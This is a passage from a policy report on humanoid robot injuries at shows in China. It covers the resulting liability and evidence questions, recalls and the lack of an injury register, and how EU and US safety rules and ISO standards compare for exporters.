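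Shenzhen's 2026 amendments show that a city can make trials easier without giving up control. They allow batch tests of cars with the same design and let whole districts open their roads. Makers must still recall cars with dangerous defects and notify the city when they update the driving system.

None of these cases shows a city waiving a safety rule to attract a robot company, and "tolerant" may only mean that paperwork is processed quickly. The greater risk is that cities never write safety rules, or issue warnings when they should stop a robot. National law limits how lenient cities can be, but it will contain little about falls until the proposed mandatory standards take effect.

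Mutual recognition could make the problem worse. Hangzhou's draft proposed that regions accept each other's robot test results. This would save makers from repeating tests, but it would also let a robot that passed a weak test in one city work in all the others. Shenzhen has a sensible safeguard for cars already on trial elsewhere. The company can reuse its paperwork but must add a safety declaration and get the city's confirmation.

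MIIT could limit the damage without waiting for the mandatory standards. It already promises favourable treatment to strong performers in the deployment programme. It could reserve that treatment for places whose public trials have a trained operator, liability insurance, a tested way to stop the robot and a duty to report every fall. Cities would still compete on money, sites and speed, but would gain nothing by dropping those conditions.

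## Responding when a robot injures someone: incidents, liability and public debate

China has no public register of robot injuries, so most of the evidence comes from newspapers and phone videos. Most of the injuries reported since late 2025 happened at shows, nearly all the victims were children, and the robot was usually within reach of its audience. The law lets injured people claim compensation, but they struggle to get the records that would explain what the robot did.

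### Incidents since 2025

The Yangtse Evening Post, a Nanjing newspaper, gives the fullest account of any case. It interviewed the science museum where a robot kicked and injured a girl, as well as the girl's mother. China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) confirmed with the company running the show that the robot was made by Unitree, and collected similar cases. Yicai, a financial news outlet, and People's Daily each report one more case.

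Foreign coverage is less useful because much of it repeats the same clips. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists five reports about a single kick in Xinjiang, which trace back to a video from the boy's mother and to the Chinese press. The case in the table with the weakest evidence is a dancing robot that reportedly hit a boy in Shaanxi. Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China* uses the word "allegedly", and the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) is an AI-generated summary. Claims that the robot was a Unitree G1 remain unconfirmed.

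The last row comes from Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

| Date and place | Robot and setting | Control | Harm | Cause | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025, Xiangyang | Unitree humanoid rehearsing near a kindergarten class in a museum | Staff operator | Girl of 5 lost four teeth and needed three stitches | Operator misjudged the distance, says the museum | Private settlement, August 2026 | Strong: Yangtse Evening Post |
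| February 2026, Chengdu | 1.6-metre humanoid at a shopping centre | Preset route | Soft-tissue injury to an older person | Robot left its route, reason unknown | None reported | Fair: China Newsweek |
| March 2026, Linyi | Four humanoids on a shopping-centre stage | Stored martial-arts routine | Injury to a boy, details unknown | Boy crossed the safety line and the robot could not break off | Rental company explained the failure to stop | Fair: Yicai, from earlier reports |
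| March 2026, Shaanxi | Dancing humanoid at a shopping centre | Unknown | Blow to a boy's face | Not established | None reported | Weak: OECD summary of a clip |
| 1 June 2026, Urumqi | Probably a Unitree G1, at an amusement park | Programmed routine, though the parents say staff controlled it | Kick to a boy's abdomen, no serious injury | Not established | Parents went to the police | Fair: AI Incident Database, from the mother's video and press reports |
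| June 2026, Wuhan | Robot dog outside a robot shop | Another child, says the family | Injury to a 2-year-old girl's forehead | Not established | Shop promised a fence | Fair: People's Daily |
| 22 October 2026, Hangzhou | Unitree H2-X at a conference | Unknown | None reported | Failed side flip, in which the robot lost part of a leg | No comment from Unitree | Fair: Global Times, from online footage |

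The table omits two well-known clips from 2025. In one, a Unitree H1 at a festival lurches towards spectators behind a barrier. In the other, an H1 hanging from a small crane thrashes its arms and legs. Neither clip shows an injury, and no first-hand investigation has established the cause of either incident. The thrashing plausibly occurred because the controller was designed to balance on the floor and got no useful response with the feet in the air, so its corrections became more violent. A frame that holds up a humanoid is therefore safe to approach only when the walking controller is off.

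A robot can also harm someone without touching them. An older woman in Macao went to hospital after a robot startled her, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). Some failures hurt nobody. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) lists one in which a humanoid made by XPeng fell on stage in Shenzhen.

### The kick in Urumqi

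The Urumqi show marked Children's Day at the botanical garden's amusement park. A humanoid in a clown wig was performing kung fu moves when it spun and kicked a boy in the abdomen. Children were standing close to it with no barrier. The organisers said the boy did not need hospital treatment, Kowal (2026) reports in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*. His mother criticised the staff for responding slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

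Accounts differ on who controlled the robot. Kowal describes a programmed routine, but according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español, in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), the parents said that staff were operating it. Both could be true, because an operator can press a button that starts a stored kick, which the robot then performs without checking who is in the way. According to the subtitle of Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026), engineers found the robot was working "as intended", but the article names no engineer.

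A rigid barrier placed far enough back would probably have prevented the injury, because it doesn't depend on software, an alert operator or an obedient child. In Xiangyang the robot took two steps forward before it spun. A robot 1.3 metres tall that takes two 30-centimetre steps and kicks with a 70-centimetre leg can hit someone 1.3 metres from where it started, or about 1.9 metres away if it then falls forward. With some margin for a child leaning over the barrier, the gap should be at least 2.5 metres, and more for routines in which the robot travels further.

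A line on the floor or a tape gives much weaker protection. Staff in Linyi had put up a safety line and repeatedly told people to stay back, but a boy climbed over the line. The rental company said its robots could not stop a performance in time once they had received the command.

An operator with a stop button would also have struggled to stop the robot in time. If the operator takes one second to react and the robot takes another half-second to stop, a child running at 3 metres per second covers 4.5 metres. Stopping a humanoid mid-kick may also make it fall, because it is standing on one leg.

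Sensors could help in a limited way. Zhou Di, an engineer on the science ministry's list of experts, told Yicai that crowds can block a robot's sensors and that robots cannot always reliably avoid people while moving fast. Checking before the movement starts would be easier, so that the robot does not kick if anyone is within two metres. That might have protected the boy in Urumqi if he was already that close, but it would not protect a child who ran in after the check.

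The organisers could also have left out the kick. Zhou said many shows do not reduce the robot's force or range of movement because they want a better spectacle. Prada, quoting the news site Futurism, puts the G1's weight at about 70 pounds (32 kg) and the torque of its joints at over 100 newton metres. At 100 newton metres, a joint turning through 90 degrees does up to 157 joules of work. That upper limit is about 18 times the kinetic energy of a 70 kg robot walking at 0.5 metres per second, the suggested maximum speed near people.

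Better training would help most with mistakes like the one in Xiangyang. A former robot renter told Yicai that a quick learner can learn to operate common models in only an hour or two, and that operators, unlike drone pilots, need no licence. One amusement park has good safety rules, but it adopted them voluntarily. Its manager told China Newsweek that the park uses four regular operators, assigns a safety officer to every show and clears the crowd before large movements.

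At a Shenzhen technology fair in 2016, a worker pressed "forward" instead of "back" and drove a robot into a glass panel, which broke and cut a visitor's ankle. According to People's Daily, the maker said the robot's open face cover had switched off its obstacle sensors.

Beijing's economic development zone has started a trial approval scheme for commercial robot shows, with safety staff and electronic fences at fixed venues, according to Yicai. The scheme should also require a physical barrier, because an electronic fence keeps the robot inside its area but does not keep children out.

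### Who has to pay

The Civil Code and the Product Quality Law divide responsibility for a robot injury among the people and companies involved, since the robot itself cannot be sued. The injured person can often claim against several of these parties.

| Party | Ground for liability | How it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's employer | Its worker was careless while doing the job | Strong if staff started the Urumqi kick with children in range |
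| Venue or organiser | It failed in its duty to keep visitors safe | Strong in Urumqi, where there was no barrier |
| Maker or seller | A defect in the robot caused the injury, even if nobody was careless | Difficult without the robot's logs |
| Guardian of a child who controlled the robot | The child caused the injury | Possible in Wuhan, alongside the shop |
| Injured child's guardian | Poor supervision can reduce the compensation | Weak in Urumqi if the organisers let children stand that close |

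On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an Opinion on AI disputes, which guides judges in applying existing law because China has no dedicated AI law. Under the Opinion, a claimant has to prove fault, such as carelessness, unless a law provides otherwise. Product liability is an exception, and the Opinion confirms that it covers defective AI products.

The hardest question is whether a maker is liable when a customer commands its robot to kick and the kick injures someone. The Product Quality Law treats a product as defective if it is unreasonably dangerous or fails a national or industry standard that protects people. No mandatory humanoid standard is in force, so a victim's family would probably have to argue that the robot was unreasonably dangerous. They could say that makers know their robots perform for children and could have added a simple check for people nearby.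 The maker would answer that the operator was in control and that the manual said to keep people away.

Under the Opinion, judges deciding whether an AI product is defective should consider its purpose, its ability to learn and how far the user controls it, according to Legal Daily. This gives the maker some help, because the more control the user has, the easier it is to blame the user. The person hurt in Chengdu would have a better claim against the maker, because that robot seems to have left its route without an order. The boy in Linyi could argue that a robot unable to interrupt a dangerous movement is badly designed, although he had crossed the safety line.

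Makers also have a defence if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence might work for an obscure failure in a learned controller, but it would be much less convincing for a robot that kicks without checking for people, now that several such injuries are public.

A court has already ruled on an injury caused by a simpler robot. In March 2024, a delivery robot in a Chaozhou restaurant hit a running child under four, cutting the child's eyebrow. The family sued for just over 10,000 yuan. The restaurant said its staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch the child, but the Xiangqiao District People's Court found too little evidence that the restaurant had met its safety duty. The court also found the guardian at fault, so it ordered the restaurant to pay half the loss.

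The ruling is encouraging for injured people because the court expected the restaurant to prove that it had taken precautions. But half of 10,000 yuan is unlikely to cover a lawyer's fees, so not many families will sue over a small injury.

### The Xiangyang claim

The Xiangyang case involved more money and more parties. The company Anda Chuangzhan ran the museum and employed the operator. The museum called the company the "first responsible party" for safety, while the company deferred to the museum on the cause. A lawyer told the Yangtse Evening Post that the company would normally be liable for its operator's mistake, but that the museum still had its own safety duty despite outsourcing the work.

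The kindergarten could be liable too. The Civil Code presumes that a kindergarten is at fault when a child under eight is hurt in its care. But if an outsider causes the injury, the outsider pays first and the kindergarten covers only a share that reflects its own failure.

By August 2026 the family had paid about 13,000 yuan in medical bills, and the company had reimbursed about 5,000 of that. The family estimated their total costs, including future treatment for scars and teeth, at more than 420,000 yuan, then reduced their demand to 150,000. The company offered 20,000 on top of medical expenses, which it called humanitarian aid rather than compensation. The museum said it could not find an institution willing to estimate the cost of future treatment. Families in such cases can usually claim later costs as they arise, but they must then negotiate again after each round of treatment.

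The newspaper published its story on 23 August. Four days later, the company said it had settled with the family, on terms it would not disclose, Yangcheng Evening News reported. The timing suggests that publicity did more to bring about a settlement than nine months of negotiation. Local officials said that staff had been testing the robot and that the show was not yet open to the public, though a kindergarten class was standing around it. The museum opened the exhibit a month after the injury and was still running robot shows in late August.

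### Getting the evidence

The Xiangyang family repeatedly asked for the operator's training records, the robot's logs and an investigation report, and said they received none of them. A video can show where the foot landed, but usually not whether the operator pressed the wrong button, the sensors missed the child or the controller failed.

The Supreme People's Court's Opinion makes it somewhat easier to obtain evidence. People can ask a court to collect evidence they cannot get themselves. If a company has no good reason for refusing to hand over records, the court may accept the other side's claim that the records would have hurt the company's case, according to Beijing News. For car accidents, the Opinion also lets courts demand complete driving-system records from makers, sellers and operators, National Business Daily reports. China needs an equally explicit rule for records from robots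 that injure people.

Neither measure helps if the robot kept no log. MIIT's proposed standard on data recording could solve that, but it would take effect in late 2028 at the earliest. Until then, an injured person or their family should act quickly:

1. Get treatment, and keep the bills and medical records.
2. Photograph the robot, its identity code if it has one, and the space between it and the audience.
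3. Ask the venue in writing to save its security footage, which it may delete after 30 days. Ask the operator to save the logs and not to update the robot.
4. Report the injury to the police, and to the market regulator if the robot may be defective.
5. Find out who employed the operator, who managed the venue, who sold the robot and who changed its software.
6. Claim against every party that may be liable, normally within three years.

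The fifth step matters because, according to China Newsweek, museums often buy Unitree robots and have them adapted for shows. A contractor the family has never heard of may have added a routine.

### Recalls and the duty to report

After a robot injures someone, a recall can protect people near other robots of the same model. The Civil Code requires makers and sellers who discover a defect after sale to stop selling the product and to warn customers or recall it. If they act too slowly, they are liable for the additional harm the delay causes. A maker that knowingly sells a defective product may also owe punitive damages if the product kills someone or seriously damages their health.

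Since 2020, companies in China have had to tell the provincial market regulator within two working days when they find that a consumer product has caused, or may cause, death or serious injury. A companion robot in a family's home should count as a consumer product, so this duty would cover it. A humanoid that a rental company buys for shows may not count, even though far more strangers come near it.

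Workplace injuries are handled separately, with employers reporting serious accidents to work safety officials. An injury at a robot show can therefore be covered by neither system. A recall also wouldn't suit every accident. It would be appropriate if a software fault made a robot leave its route, but not if the organiser failed to put up a barrier.

SAMR could deal with part of the gap by stating that the consumer rules cover robots performing in public, whoever owns them.

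### Tolerance and calls for limits

Public reaction depends heavily on whether anyone was hurt. When the H2-X lost part of its leg, some users of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, called such failures a natural part of technological progress. Others wanted a stronger structure and more testing, Global Times reported. Investors seemed unconcerned, since Unitree's shares rose 20% the next day.

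Officials have also asked for some patience with new technology. In March 2026 the president of the Supreme People's Court told the national legislature that courts had grasped the "margin for error" in innovation (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*). He was speaking about AI cases in general, and the September Opinion still makes companies pay for defective products.

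The injuries to children led to firmer demands. Yicai found that after the Xiangyang case, many internet users asked why robot accidents were not handled like car accidents. Luo Sikai, a lawyer it interviewed, said that traffic police investigate a crash and issue a finding on each party's responsibility, but after a robot injury there is often no trusted third party to do this, and the victim has to go to court.

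State media have published similar criticism. People's Daily quoted Zhang Li, a law professor, who wants entry conditions, safety assessments and incident reports for humanoids in shopping centres, schools, care homes and other public places. Zheng Fei, another law professor, suggested shifting some of the burden of proof to companies when they hold most of the evidence. TVB News reported that a Hong Kong legislator asked whether developers should have to keep records of their algorithms' decisions. The Hong Kong government promised only to monitor the technology and act when necessary.

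Weibo posts and published comments do not measure how many people hold each view, because people who post are not a random sample and editors choose which comments to print. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and the question was not about robots that hurt people. A useful survey would ask parents how close they would let a child stand to a performing humanoid, and whether a fence around the robot would change their answer.

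The two attitudes can be reconciled, because regulators can allow robots to attempt flips on an empty stage and forbid them near a crowd. A failed flip on an empty stage might break the robot's leg, but its engineers can learn from the failure. Near a crowd, the same flip endangers people who never agreed to take part in a test.

### Why there is no reliable injury rate

An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by the time robots spend near people. China lacks good figures for either.

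The table lists five reported injuries at humanoid shows and rehearsals between November 2025 and June 2026, and none in the following five months. If 10,000 robots each performed for 100 hours in that year, the rate would be five injuries per million hours. If only 2,000 robots performed, for 25 hours each, it would be 100 per million. If the press also missed nine out of ten injuries, it would be 1,000 per million, which is 200 times the lowest estimate. These assumptions are invented, but nothing published rules out any of them.

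Injuries may well be under-reported. The robot in Xiangyang kicked a girl in the face in front of her class, yet the case attracted wide attention only nine months later. The former renter who spoke to Yicai had heard of other children colliding with robots during shows. Newspapers are also more likely to report a spinning kick caught on video than a bruise in a warehouse, so children at shows may make up a smaller share of all injuries than they do in the table.

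China had 153,000 companies connected with robot rental in April 2026, according to Yicai, but that figure does not show how many robots they own or how often they use them. Insurers also lack the data to set prices, because they have almost no past claims and robot makers may not want to share their data.

A public register would need to record both injuries and operating hours. SAMR would be better placed than MIIT to run it, because SAMR handles recalls and is not responsible for the industry's growth. Each injury report could give the robot's identity code, software version, task and control mode, the distance to the nearest person, any barrier and the injury. Owners would also report the hours their robots spent near people, even if no accidents occurred. The public version could leave out the victim's name.

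Makers may object that a register would punish honest companies and produce frightening headlines. Publishing injury rates would partly address this objection, since a company with thousands of robots could have the most injuries and still have one of the safest models. Penalties for hiding an injury would have to be much heavier than anything a company might lose by reporting it. Otherwise, a rental company with one robot and a full schedule of shows would have good reason to pay the injured person's family and not report the injury.

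## Selling a Chinese robot in Europe and the United States: how the rules compare

A Chinese robot sold abroad comes under different safety rules, and its maker faces different consequences if the robot hurts someone. Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to sell a two-legged, 70 kg humanoid to a car-parts factory in Germany and a warehouse in Ohio. Before the German sale, the company must assess the robot's risks, keep the evidence and declare in writing that the robot meets EU law. The Ohio sale needs no general approval, but an injured worker could sue the company for a large sum.

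Europe took 26.5% of China's robot exports by value in 2025 and the United States took 6%, according to the Ministry of Commerce guide. Those figures predate the customs code that presumably covers humanoids.

### Getting into the European Union

The main EU law is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027. Many documents still give the original date of 14 January, which the EU later corrected, as the consultancy IBF Solutions explains.

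The regulation sets goals for nearly all machines, so it covers humanoids without naming them. Two of the goals are especially hard for a two-legged robot to meet. A machine must be stable enough not to tip over or fall, and a power failure must not create a dangerous situation. A humanoid that collapses when it loses power has trouble meeting either goal. The regulation takes account of what is technically possible, so the maker could argue that nobody can yet build a two-legged robot that always falls safely. The maker would then have to reduce the risk in other ways, for example by keeping workers out of the robot's reach while it walks.

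The Ministry of Commerce guide describes the route to market in six steps, which for this robot would look like this:

1. Find out which laws apply. Besides the Machinery Regulation, there are EU rules on radio equipment, electromagnetic interference and hazardous substances.
2. Assess the risks in normal work, maintenance and breakdowns.
3. Choose a conformity assessment procedure.
4. Have the robot tested, and fix what fails.
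5. Compile a technical file and sign the EU declaration of conformity.
6. Attach the CE mark, at least 5 mm high, with the maker's name, address and model number.

The CE mark is the maker's own statement that the robot complies, and no government issues it. The Shenzhen company also needs a business inside the EU, such as an importer, that the authorities can hold responsible.

Harmonised standards make the second and fourth steps easier. If a robot meets a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker can use another method, but must show that it works equally well. Meeting China's GB/T 48317 series does not create this presumption, so a good result against it is only supporting evidence.

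### When an outside body must assess the robot

Most makers can assess their own machines. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need third-party assessment, including vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. Two of the six apply when machine learning performs a safety function. They cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and machines with such systems built in.

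The Shenzhen company's design could therefore determine who assesses its robot. If a conventional laser scanner slows the robot near people and a neural network only plans its work, the company can probably do the assessment itself. If a neural network recognises people in camera images and triggers the slowdown, the company may need a notified body, a testing organisation that an EU country has authorised to do such assessments.

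The word "self-evolving" is open to interpretation. A maker could argue that a network does not evolve if the maker stops training it before sale. An inspector could reply that the network's behaviour still came from training, which makes it hard to check. The maker should get a notified body's written opinion before finishing the design.

It is unclear whether a learned balance controller counts as a safety function. The controller lets the robot do its job, but it also keeps a 70 kg machine from falling on someone. If keeping upright is a safety function, many humanoids with learned control will need outside assessment. If it isn't, their most dangerous behaviour could avoid that assessment, and makers have a financial reason to prefer this reading. The European Commission should settle the question in its guidance.

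The annexes listed by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, include three procedures that involve an outside body. In a type examination, the body examines a sample, and the maker must keep building the same product. Under full quality assurance, the body approves and monitors the maker's system for design and production. In unit verification, it checks each robot individually. A company that updates its software every month would probably find full quality assurance the most practical, because it covers how the company makes changes.

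The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Logs of interventions and of new versions of safety software must cover five years. These records would help a family like the one in Xiangyang find out what the robot did. A rental company that added a kicking routine the maker had not planned could also become the legal manufacturer of the altered robot and take on all of a manufacturer's duties.

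### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Several European laws take effect at different times, so a humanoid sold in 2026 and an identical one sold in 2028 will face different requirements.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited security flaws and severe security incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products that reach the market after this date |
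| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: duties for listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: the remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for AI safety requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The last entry results from a change in July 2026. The AI Act would have applied its high-risk requirements directly to robots whose AI performs safety functions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery out of that regime to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

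KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and was long contentious. The sharpest criticism came from two European trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record of why. Makers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

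For about 18 months after January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the additional AI requirements. Workers will still have some protection during this gap, because the regulation already has some rules on learned safety functions and records. The original AI Act timetable would have introduced the requirements in August 2027, so the delay is a year if the Commission meets its deadline. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, rightly notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

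The AI Act still applies to parts of a robot unrelated to machine safety, such as a companion robot's conversation. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It also requires that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. UBTech would have to consider both rules before selling its lifelike U1 in Europe, and would face further duties for the robot's emotion recognition from December 2027.

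The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected products, requires a maker to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its robot. From December 2027, the maker must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A Chinese exporter must also obey China's two-day reporting rule and its limits on sending details of flaws abroad, so the exporter's lawyers need to work out how to comply with both sets of rules before a flaw is discovered.

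### Getting into the United States

No American agency approves humanoids in general before sale, but a robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth needs certification from the Federal Communications Commission, and a medical robot may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. American restrictions on Chinese robots could also keep a robot out of the country for reasons unrelated to fall safety.

In the Ohio warehouse, the employer has most of the safety duties. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no regulation specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. Rules on machine guards and maintenance also apply. OSHA's maintenance rule normally requires a worker to isolate a machine from its energy sources before repairing it, and a standing humanoid may fall when it loses power.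 The warehouse therefore has to hang the robot from a frame or lay it down first.

The main US robot standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, published by the industry group A3. Parts 1 and 2 adopt ISO 10218. Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for the companies that install robots. Part 3 is for users and covers operating, maintaining and retiring robots, as well as training. The standard is voluntary, but OSHA can use it to show that the industry recognised a hazard, and an injured worker's lawyer can ask why the maker did not follow it.

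The safety testing company UL publishes standards for robots, including UL 1740 for robotic equipment and UL 3300 for service and consumer robots. No federal law requires every robot to carry a UL mark, but OSHA generally expects electrical equipment in workplaces to have approval from a recognised laboratory, such as UL. The Shenzhen company could legally ship a robot without a mark, but the warehouse might not be allowed to use it.

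In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates humanoids for the home. The commission does not approve most products before sale, but a company must report to it within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. However, an outside laboratory must test children's products before they are sold.

Injuries are also more visible in the United States than in China. OSHA publishes reports of severe workplace injuries, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates national injury numbers from a sample of hospital emergency departments. Neither source records how many hours robots work near people, so they could not be used to calculate an injury rate for humanoids.

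### Lawsuits in the two markets

The United States relies on private lawsuits for much of the safety enforcement that other places handle through approval. Workers' compensation usually prevents employees from suing their employer, so a worker injured by the Ohio robot has a strong reason to sue its maker. The worker can argue that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and a court can order the maker to hand over logs, test results and internal emails. Many lawyers take such cases for a share of the award. Awards can reach millions of dollars, whereas OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550 in 2025.

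This threat works poorly against a maker with no American assets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that a New Jersey man could not sue an English manufacturer in his state's courts over a metal-cutting machine that badly injured his hand. The company had sold through an American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey. The same reasoning could protect a Chinese maker, and even a worker who won might struggle to collect the money in China. The Ohio warehouse should therefore require the seller to carry American liability insurance.

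The EU's new liability rules avoid much of this problem by making the importer liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU. They treat software as a product and cover defects that the manufacturer introduces through an update. If a company defies a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. China's Supreme People's Court took a similar but weaker position in its September 2026 Opinion.

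### What the three ISO standards cover

ISO standards are voluntary, but Europe and the United States both rely on them. Which one applies depends mainly on where the robot works.

| Standard | Main subject | Stage | Gap for a humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published | Walking, and places open to the public |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Published; still under revision in March 2026 | No agreed test for a two-legged robot's falls |
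| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that need power to balance | Committee draft in June 2026 | Homes, shops and streets |

According to its published scope (ISO, 2025), part 1 of ISO 10218 treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" because the risks also depend on the gripper, the task and the workplace. Part 2 covers those. Part 1 excludes mobility hazards when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so it can help with a humanoid's arms but does not properly cover its legs.

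The 2025 edition also divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements and includes a test for the maximum force of Class I robots, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. It adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. A maker that designs only for China's older GB 11291.1 will have more work to do before exporting.

ISO 13482 is the closest match for a humanoid that serves hotel guests or helps at home. It covers physical contact, loss of stability and harm from a robot's wrong decisions. The Ministry of Commerce guide listed a new edition as still in preparation in March 2026, so a maker should check which edition applies before booking tests. China's GB/T 36530 follows the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, so Chinese and European standards are more alike for service robots than for industrial ones.

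ISO 25785-1 is the only one of the three designed around balance. ISO intends it to address all significant hazards when people use the robots as intended or misuse them in foreseeable ways. A second part will cover complete installations. The draft still has to go through more votes, and its requirements may change.

The standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will leave out many of the humanoids that have hurt people in China. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. The standard would not cover the humanoid that helped traffic police in Hangzhou, because the robot worked on a public street, and probably also because an operator steered it.

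### How hard a robot may hit someone

Contact-force limits set how hard a robot may press against or strike a person who works beside it. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification; ISO has since incorporated its content into ISO 10218. They are based largely on the pressure at which healthy adults start to feel pain, which is well below the level that causes serious injury.

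The specification allows a robot that traps someone against a wall to press on their chest with a steady force of up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg. A brief blow to the chest may reach 280 newtons if the person is free to move back.

To estimate the force of a blow, engineers can treat the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, attached to a 40 kg upper body. Suppose the 70 kg humanoid walks into a worker at 0.5 m/s, the suggested maximum near people in the Chinese standards:

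- Combined mass: 1 ÷ (1/40 + 1/70) = 25.5 kg
- Peak force: 0.5 × √(25.5 × 25,000) = about 400 newtons

That is over 40% above the limit, and the robot would have to slow to about 0.35 m/s to stay within it. The calculation treats the robot as a rigid block, and padding or flexible joints would reduce the force. But a robot that meets the Chinese speed figure may still exceed the international limit, so its maker has to measure the force. ISO published a test method for this in 2023.

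A lighter part can move faster. If an arm strikes with an effective mass of 3 kg, the same method allows about 1.06 m/s.

A falling humanoid could far exceed these limits. At 280 newtons, the chest in this model absorbs about 1.6 joules, and even a tenth of the energy from a 70 kg humanoid's fall could be nearly 40 times that. The specification also permits no blow to the face or skull, and its figures are for adults at work, so a show organiser could not use them to justify letting a child stand within reach of a kicking robot.

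### What the Commerce Ministry tells exporters

The Ministry of Commerce guide presents foreign technical rules mainly as trade barriers that companies must learn to overcome. It gives practical advice on laboratories, documents and local representatives. It also warns that foreign regulators now examine human interaction, privacy and AI ethics in service and humanoid robots, as well as mechanical safety. A company that doesn't meet the requirements could lose access to the market, pay heavy fines or owe compensation.

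The warning is useful, but an exporter should not rely on the guide for details:

- It gives both 14 and 20 January 2027 for the Machinery Regulation.
- It uses collaborative robots, which work beside people, as an example of machines that need a notified body. What matters under the new regulation is whether machine learning performs a safety function.
- It describes UL certification as voluntary in one place and partly compulsory in another.
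- It lists a compulsory "RIA" certificate for industrial robots in the United States. R15.06 is voluntary, and federal law requires no such certificate.
- It dates the Cyber Resilience Act to December 2025, though the EU adopted it in October 2024.

The guide also appeared four months before the EU changed its rules on AI in machinery. Most of its mistakes would lead a cautious company to pay for tests it does not need. But the guide also suggests that makers of some home robots can assess their own products as "low-risk". This mistake could do more harm, because a home humanoid that uses a neural network to avoid people might need an outside assessment.

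### The three systems side by side

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | General product law is binding; humanoid standards are voluntary, with nine mandatory ones proposed | Machinery Regulation is binding; standards are voluntary | Workplace and consumer law are binding; most robot standards are voluntary |
| Who assesses the robot before sale | No general requirement; CR certification is optional | Usually the maker; an outside body for some learned safety functions | No general requirement; workplaces often need a laboratory's mark |
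| Balance and falls | General safety duty; no fall test | Must be stable and safe if power fails; no fall test | Employer's general duty; no fall test |
| Learned behaviour | Mostly advisory | Some binding rules from January 2027, more by August 2028 | No general federal rule for robots |
| Updates | Advisory: reassess after major changes | Version records; security updates from December 2027 | No general duty, but makers risk recalls and lawsuits |
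| Ethics | Advisory for robots; binding for some companion AI services | Bans on some manipulation; disclosure of AI | No general federal rule; some state laws on companion chatbots |
| Incident reporting | Two working days for dangerous consumer products; employers report serious accidents | Makers report accidents with consumer products; AI incident rules due by August 2028 | Employers report deaths in 8 hours and hospital admissions in 24; makers report serious consumer hazards in 24 |
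| Liability | Maker or seller pays for defects; awards are often modest | Maker or importer pays; courts can order disclosure | Maker or seller pays; awards can be very large |

### Is China laxer?

China requires less of a maker than the EU does before it can sell a humanoid. From January 2027, the Shenzhen company will need a risk assessment, a technical file and a signed declaration to sell its robot in Germany, and it may also need a notified body. In China it can sell the same robot without a certificate, though it has a general duty to make the robot safe.

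China and the United States are closer in strictness. Neither requires general approval before sale, and China has gone further in giving robots identity codes and regulating companion AI. The United States is stricter after an injury, at least when the victim can bring the maker or seller to court. American companies have to consider the risk of a ruinous verdict before they ship a robot, whereas a family in China may wait months for a small settlement.

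Some comparisons make China's rules look weaker than they are. Liu, for example, compares China's 2026 standards system with the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation. The Chinese document is a plan for standards, so it looks weak next to two binding laws. It would be fairer to compare the EU laws with China's Product Quality Law, which is also binding but much less detailed.

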